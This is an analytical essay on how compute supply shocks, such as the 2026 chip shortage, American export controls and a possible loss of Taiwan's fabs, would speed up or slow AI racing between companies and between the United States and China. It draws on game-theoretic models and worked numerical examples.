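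In the experiment's exploratory analysis, players who fell behind chose unsafe moves more often. When both players had just played safe, each extra step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. That effect was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared when the player had just made an unsafe move. A rival's last move predicted unsafe moves more reliably. The experiment is therefore better evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors than it is for any exact effect of the gap.

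Together, the models predict that a shock should increase racing if it narrows the gap between leader and follower, and reduce it if it widens the gap. Forecasters can test this prediction, though it is firmer for companies than for hostile states, because a hostile state that falls far behind may take more risks.

### The same 50 per cent cut, applied equally and unequally

Suppose the leader has 200 units of compute, the follower has 100, and enmity is 0.5. The effect of a cut depends on how compute turns into capability, which Armstrong's model does not specify. In the table's first version, each doubling of compute adds 0.2 to capability. In the second, capability is proportional to compute, at 0.002 per unit. Both versions start with a capability gap of 0.2.

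| Who loses half their compute | Leader | Follower | Chance of disaster if each doubling adds the same | Chance of disaster if capability is proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 100 | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 100 | 50 | 60% | 80% |
| Only the follower | 200 | 50 | 20% | 40% |
| Only the leader | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The doubling version fits Whitfill and colleagues' estimates of the returns to compute better. In that version, an equal cut changes nothing because the follower is still one doubling behind. The percentages are illustrative, but the order of the rows is informative. A cut that falls only on the follower is the safest, and one that falls only on the leader is the most dangerous.

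A cut also changes how long the leader could stop and still stay ahead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying slows as the gap closes, so a stopped leader stays ahead for longer than its original lead. If copying initially contributes u times as much as the follower's own research,

months to catch up ÷ months of lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

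With u = 4, a leader that is six months ahead and stops advancing has 12 months to be careful. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so halving the follower's compute slows its own research by 29 per cent. If nothing else changes, the 12 months become about 14. This holds whether or not the leader also loses compute, because a leader that has stopped isn't using its chips to advance. An equal cut therefore doesn't change the gap but gives the leader slightly more time to be careful.

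### How a shock could intensify racing

Developers who fear a shortage order more chips than they need. Suppose two developers each want 50 chips, only 80 are available, and the supplier shares them in proportion to orders. If both order 50, each gets 40. If one doubles its order, it gets 53 and the other gets 27. If both double, each gets 40 again, but the supplier now has orders for 200 chips. According to CNAS, customers over-ordered like this in the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, and chipmakers that expanded to meet the inflated orders then lost money. That made chipmakers cautious about expanding, which is one reason AI chips are scarce now.

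Large advance purchases of compute can also speed up releases, because a company committed to years of payments needs revenue to cover them, and releasing a new model is one way to get it. This is an inference from the companies' finances, and nobody has shown that such commitments have shortened a safety test.

A leader that expects its lead to shrink has a reason to use it while it lasts. In Gan's example, a follower with less compute than the leader needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but a follower with equal compute needs only 4.4. A shock that equalised their compute would therefore remove almost two-thirds of the time the leader could pause before being caught.

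Governments might also take control of scarce chips. China told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips in late 2025, and CNAS wants the United States to treat chips as a strategic resource and favour democracies when it allows exports. State control could reduce the number of teams by merging companies that now compete, but it could also turn a commercial rivalry into a national one. If enmity in Armstrong's model rose from 0.5 to 0.8 while the lead stayed at 0.2, the chance of disaster would rise from 60 to 75 per cent.

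The loss of Taiwan would narrow the gap between American and Chinese compute the most. Suppose American developers have five times as much compute as Chinese ones, and both would normally grow 2.6-fold a year. In the earlier forecast, the loss of the fabs left the world's stock only 24 per cent larger after two years. At that rate, American compute would grow from 5 units to 6.2. Without the shock, Chinese compute would have grown from 1 unit to 6.76. If Chinese factories were going to supply half of that increase and still do, Chinese compute reaches 3.9 units and the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 5 to 1.6. If they were going to supply only a fifth, Chinese compute reaches 2.2 units and the ratio falls to 2.9.

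This calculation probably overstates how well China would fare. Its plants rely on foreign tools and spare parts, its supply of high-bandwidth memory partly depends on stocks bought before the American controls, and a war would bring new sanctions. Losing Taiwan's chips would still fairly clearly hurt American developers more, because they depend on Taiwan for almost all their new chips, while China has spent years preparing to do without it.

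### How a shock could slow racing

Dearer compute makes both capability research and safety research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask which of them suffers more. In their model, a developer spends compute Xₚ on performance and Xₛ on safety:

performance = B × Xₚ^β

safety = A × Xₛ^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B are constants, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it gets more capable. If a developer halves both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by 0.5^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, safety falls by 16 per cent if θ is 0.5 and rises by 19 per cent if θ is 1.5. For identical competitors, a higher compute price makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. No agreed measurement of θ exists for current AI systems, so a higher price could make the race either safer or less safe.

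Jensen and colleagues also studied the effect of making compute cheaper for one competitor. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous if it brings two rivals level, but one large enough to put a developer far ahead makes it safer. In the case they consider more likely, where safety gets much harder as performance rises, it is better to help the more productive developer. A government rationing chips after a shock would face the same choice, and giving developers equal shares could be the riskier policy.

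A shock could also leave fewer able rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Losing weaker developers would shift resources away from speed, provided the survivors aren't close together. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes that a competitor speeds up when a lead still looks catchable, and notes that a lead that looked insurmountable would discourage it. News of a rival's progress can prompt a quick response. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

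Safety researchers would have longer to prepare if capability advanced more slowly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate, with danger beginning when the most advanced developer passes it. Suppose the threshold rises at 0.4 times the developers' full speed. In a year of racing, the leader moves 7.2 months of progress further past it. If a shock halves the developers' speed, the leader moves only 1.2 months further.

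The safety threshold in this model rises at the same rate whatever happens to compute. But real safety research needs chips too, and a developer short of chips might cut safety research before product work. Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain but doesn't guarantee it. Both firms still race when the danger is low enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as they do.

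A shock might make it easier to agree on limits, because nobody has to give up expansion that they can't get anyway. Gan's model supplies a more specific reason. If two countries pause while their compute keeps growing, a cheat can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years, which leaves the other side less time to detect cheating and respond. The inspections needed to deter cheating rise as that time shrinks:

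required detections per month = 0.383 ÷ months available to respond

The required rate is 0.032 at the start and 0.067 after two years. Both countries would pay for a rate of up to 0.056, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. If a shock stopped compute growth, the required rate would stop rising. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which is faster than the world's total compute is growing, so the required rate may rise more slowly than this.

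A secret project would still be possible if new chips were scarce, because a leading developer can already train some frontier models on a small part of the chips it has. Inspectors would therefore have to watch existing data centres as well as new deliveries. A country whose factories survived the shock would also have little reason to sign an agreement.

The heads of leading AI companies have said they would slow down together. Asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would back a pause if every competitor joined, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote that reply in *Racing to Ruin*, along with the view of Anthropic's Dario Amodei that an enforceable agreement is very hard to reach. In their model, a firm facing a high risk of disaster stops only if its rival does. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both can keep racing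 until disaster strikes. A chip shortage alone doesn't ensure that they learn this in time.

### The 2026 contest for compute

The memory and wafer shortage of 2026 is evidence of how developers behave when they can't get enough compute. Unlike a supply shock, it happened because demand outgrew supply, and production never fell. It is therefore more useful for understanding hoarding and bargaining than for predicting what happens when a leader suddenly loses its advantage.

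Developers competed for customers instead of easing off. Anthropic counted usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily against subscribers' allowances (Alderson, 2026, *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*). When Anthropic capped peak use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. Anthropic also scheduled training around peak hours, according to the same report, so customers took priority over research for part of the day.

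OpenAI spent heavily on compute in advance, while Anthropic was more cautious. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned that a company that bought too much would go bankrupt if demand fell short, and that there was "no hedge on earth" against this. Axios reported that he preferred to lose some customers in the short term. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in four months, reaching an annual rate of $30 billion in April, according to CNAS.

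Anthropic then bought on a similar scale. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the company rushed to secure capacity from SpaceX, Google and others after unexpected demand for its coding and office tools. A newsletter by Parekh (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion. These totals spread over many years and partly depend on unbuilt data centres, so they overstate how much compute either company can use soon.

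Rivals also traded with one another. xAI, which had merged with Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February, rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reports that SpaceX had struggled to use the site for its own Grok models because of slow connections and mismatched chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that by late November SpaceX was earning more than half its money by renting compute to those two companies, while Musk sidelined projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

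This is the clearest observed case of scarcity reducing the number of competitors. A developer that had been racing decided that its chips were worth more to its competitors. But those chips went to two of the leaders, which probably sped them up. The deal also gives SpaceX power over Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *Anthropic, Amended*, a commentary on Anthropic's share-sale filing, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. At full delivery, the agreements cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month. In a real supply shock, SpaceX could raise the price or take the chips back.

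The shortage also widened the gap between the United States and China. In March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China, the company moved its capacity at TSMC to newer Vera Rubin chips for American customers. With spare capacity, it could have made both.

Changes in the pace of releases are harder to interpret. Progress at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up during the shortage, but AI systems that help with research or chips the companies had bought earlier could explain that. Counting releases before and after the shortage wouldn't resolve this, because companies now publish many small updates and hold some models back. In April, for example, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding security flaws.

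In September, Amodei called for developers to slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to back international work on the tools needed for a slowdown. These calls came during a severe compute shortage, but their stated reason was safety. The companies kept buying compute, so the shortage at least didn't lead to a truce.

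### Export controls as a one-sided shock

American export controls are the closest thing to a real test of a supply cut that falls only on the follower. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, closed a loophole that allowed sales of slightly slower versions a year later, and added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024. It has since relaxed some rules, and allowed H200 sales in principle in December 2025.

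In 2023, before the export rules tightened, Chinese companies stockpiled chips. Four of the largest internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion of the slower NVIDIA chips that were still legal. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which were among these slower chips. These stocks delayed the effect of the controls, so results from 2023 and 2024 understate what a lasting cut in supply would do.

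By early 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's database of large AI clusters, and China had about 15 per cent. The database covers only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners disclose less than American ones. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier in capability by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

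A fivefold compute gap and a seven-month capability gap are consistent. The compute needed to match an existing capability falls about sixfold a year, while the leader's compute grows about 2.6-fold. A follower with a fifth of the leader's compute can therefore match what the leader did t years ago, where

(6 × 2.6)^t = 5, so t = 0.59 years, or seven months

The exact match is partly luck. The formula assumes the follower learns all the leader's methods and that both put the same share of their compute into training. If the compute needed fell 16-fold a year, as a higher estimate suggests, the gap would be five months. With the sixfold figure, halving China's compute alone would add only three months, whatever the starting ratio.

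The export controls probably slowed Chinese developers, since DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was getting advanced chips, not money. But they didn't visibly widen the capability gap, and nobody knows how small it would have been without them. They also didn't discourage China from competing. Beijing set up a $47 billion chip fund in 2024 and pushed its data centres towards Chinese processors. We have no good before-and-after measure of how much safety testing Chinese developers did, so we can use the export controls to test the models' assumption about compute but not their prediction about how careful developers will be.

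The controls widen the gap in compute in peacetime, but they have also pushed China to build a supply chain that doesn't need Taiwan, which would narrow the gap in a war. With a compute ratio of 1.6, the same formula gives a lag of only about two months, or three if the leader's compute had nearly stopped growing.

### Applying the test to other shocks

The two races need separate forecasts because the same shock changes a different gap in each. The table lists whether each type of shock is likely to intensify or slow racing, and the kind of evidence behind that judgment.

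| Shock | American companies | United States and China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chip shortage, as in 2026 | Fiercer buying, and weaker developers rent out their chips | Gap widens if American buyers come first | Observed, though other causes were at work |
| Tighter American export controls | Little direct change | Compute gap widens, and China builds its own supply | Observed, without a comparison case |
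| Gulf closure that chipmakers can outbid | Little change | Little change | Chip output observed; effect on racing inferred |
| Five-month blockade, mild version | Renters briefly lose ground | Gap narrows slightly | Modelled |
| Loss of Taiwan's leading fabs | Fewer able rivals | Gap narrows sharply | Modelled |

The last row is the most important and has the least evidence. A government that saw its lead disappearing might also combine its companies' compute, which would end much of the race between them but intensify the race with other countries.

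### Whether dependence on Taiwan makes war more likely

The race could also affect the chance of the shock. If the loss of Taiwan's fabs would erase most of the American lead in compute, China has a reason to threaten them that it didn't have when AI mattered less. A simplified version of Beijing's calculation is

gain from attacking = value of controlling Taiwan + improvement in China's relative AI position − chips that China would lose − expected cost of American intervention

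The main argument that dependence prevents war, often called the *silicon shield*, is that war would put at risk the large numbers of ordinary chips China buys from Taiwan, and that the United States has more reason to defend an island that makes most of its AI processors. An attacker also couldn't expect to capture a working industry, because the fabs need Dutch machines, foreign materials and engineers who might have left.

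Export controls weaken that argument. China can no longer legally buy the most advanced AI chips that TSMC makes, so it would lose less by destroying the plants. An attack would also improve its AI position more, because the controls helped create the gap that the attack would close. New plants in Arizona reduce what China would gain by stopping Taiwan's output, but they also reduce America's need to intervene.

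If Beijing believed that a few more years of American progress would be decisive, it might attack the fabs before then, but if it expected Chinese chips to catch up, it would have a reason to wait. An attack wouldn't remove the chips already in American data centres, so it would do little to stop a capability that was only months away. There are also less drastic options. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals for the two countries to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres.

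Past Taiwan Strait crises don't show which effect is stronger. Those of 1954 and 1958 came before Taiwan had a chip industry, and TSMC was only eight years old in 1995. Only the 2022 crisis happened when the world depended heavily on Taiwan's chips, and it began before the first broad controls on AI chips. Little of the evidence on China's present intentions concerns chips. The feedback loop that Domino Theory describes between AI competition and military tension is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

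A forecaster should therefore be slow to cite AI as a reason to raise the 6 per cent annual chance of a blockade. People who make such estimates already know about TSMC, so adjusting for AI could count the same reason twice. The case for an adjustment would be stronger if Chinese officials began to describe the fabs as a military target, or if China made enough AI chips to do without Taiwan while American developers still depended on it.
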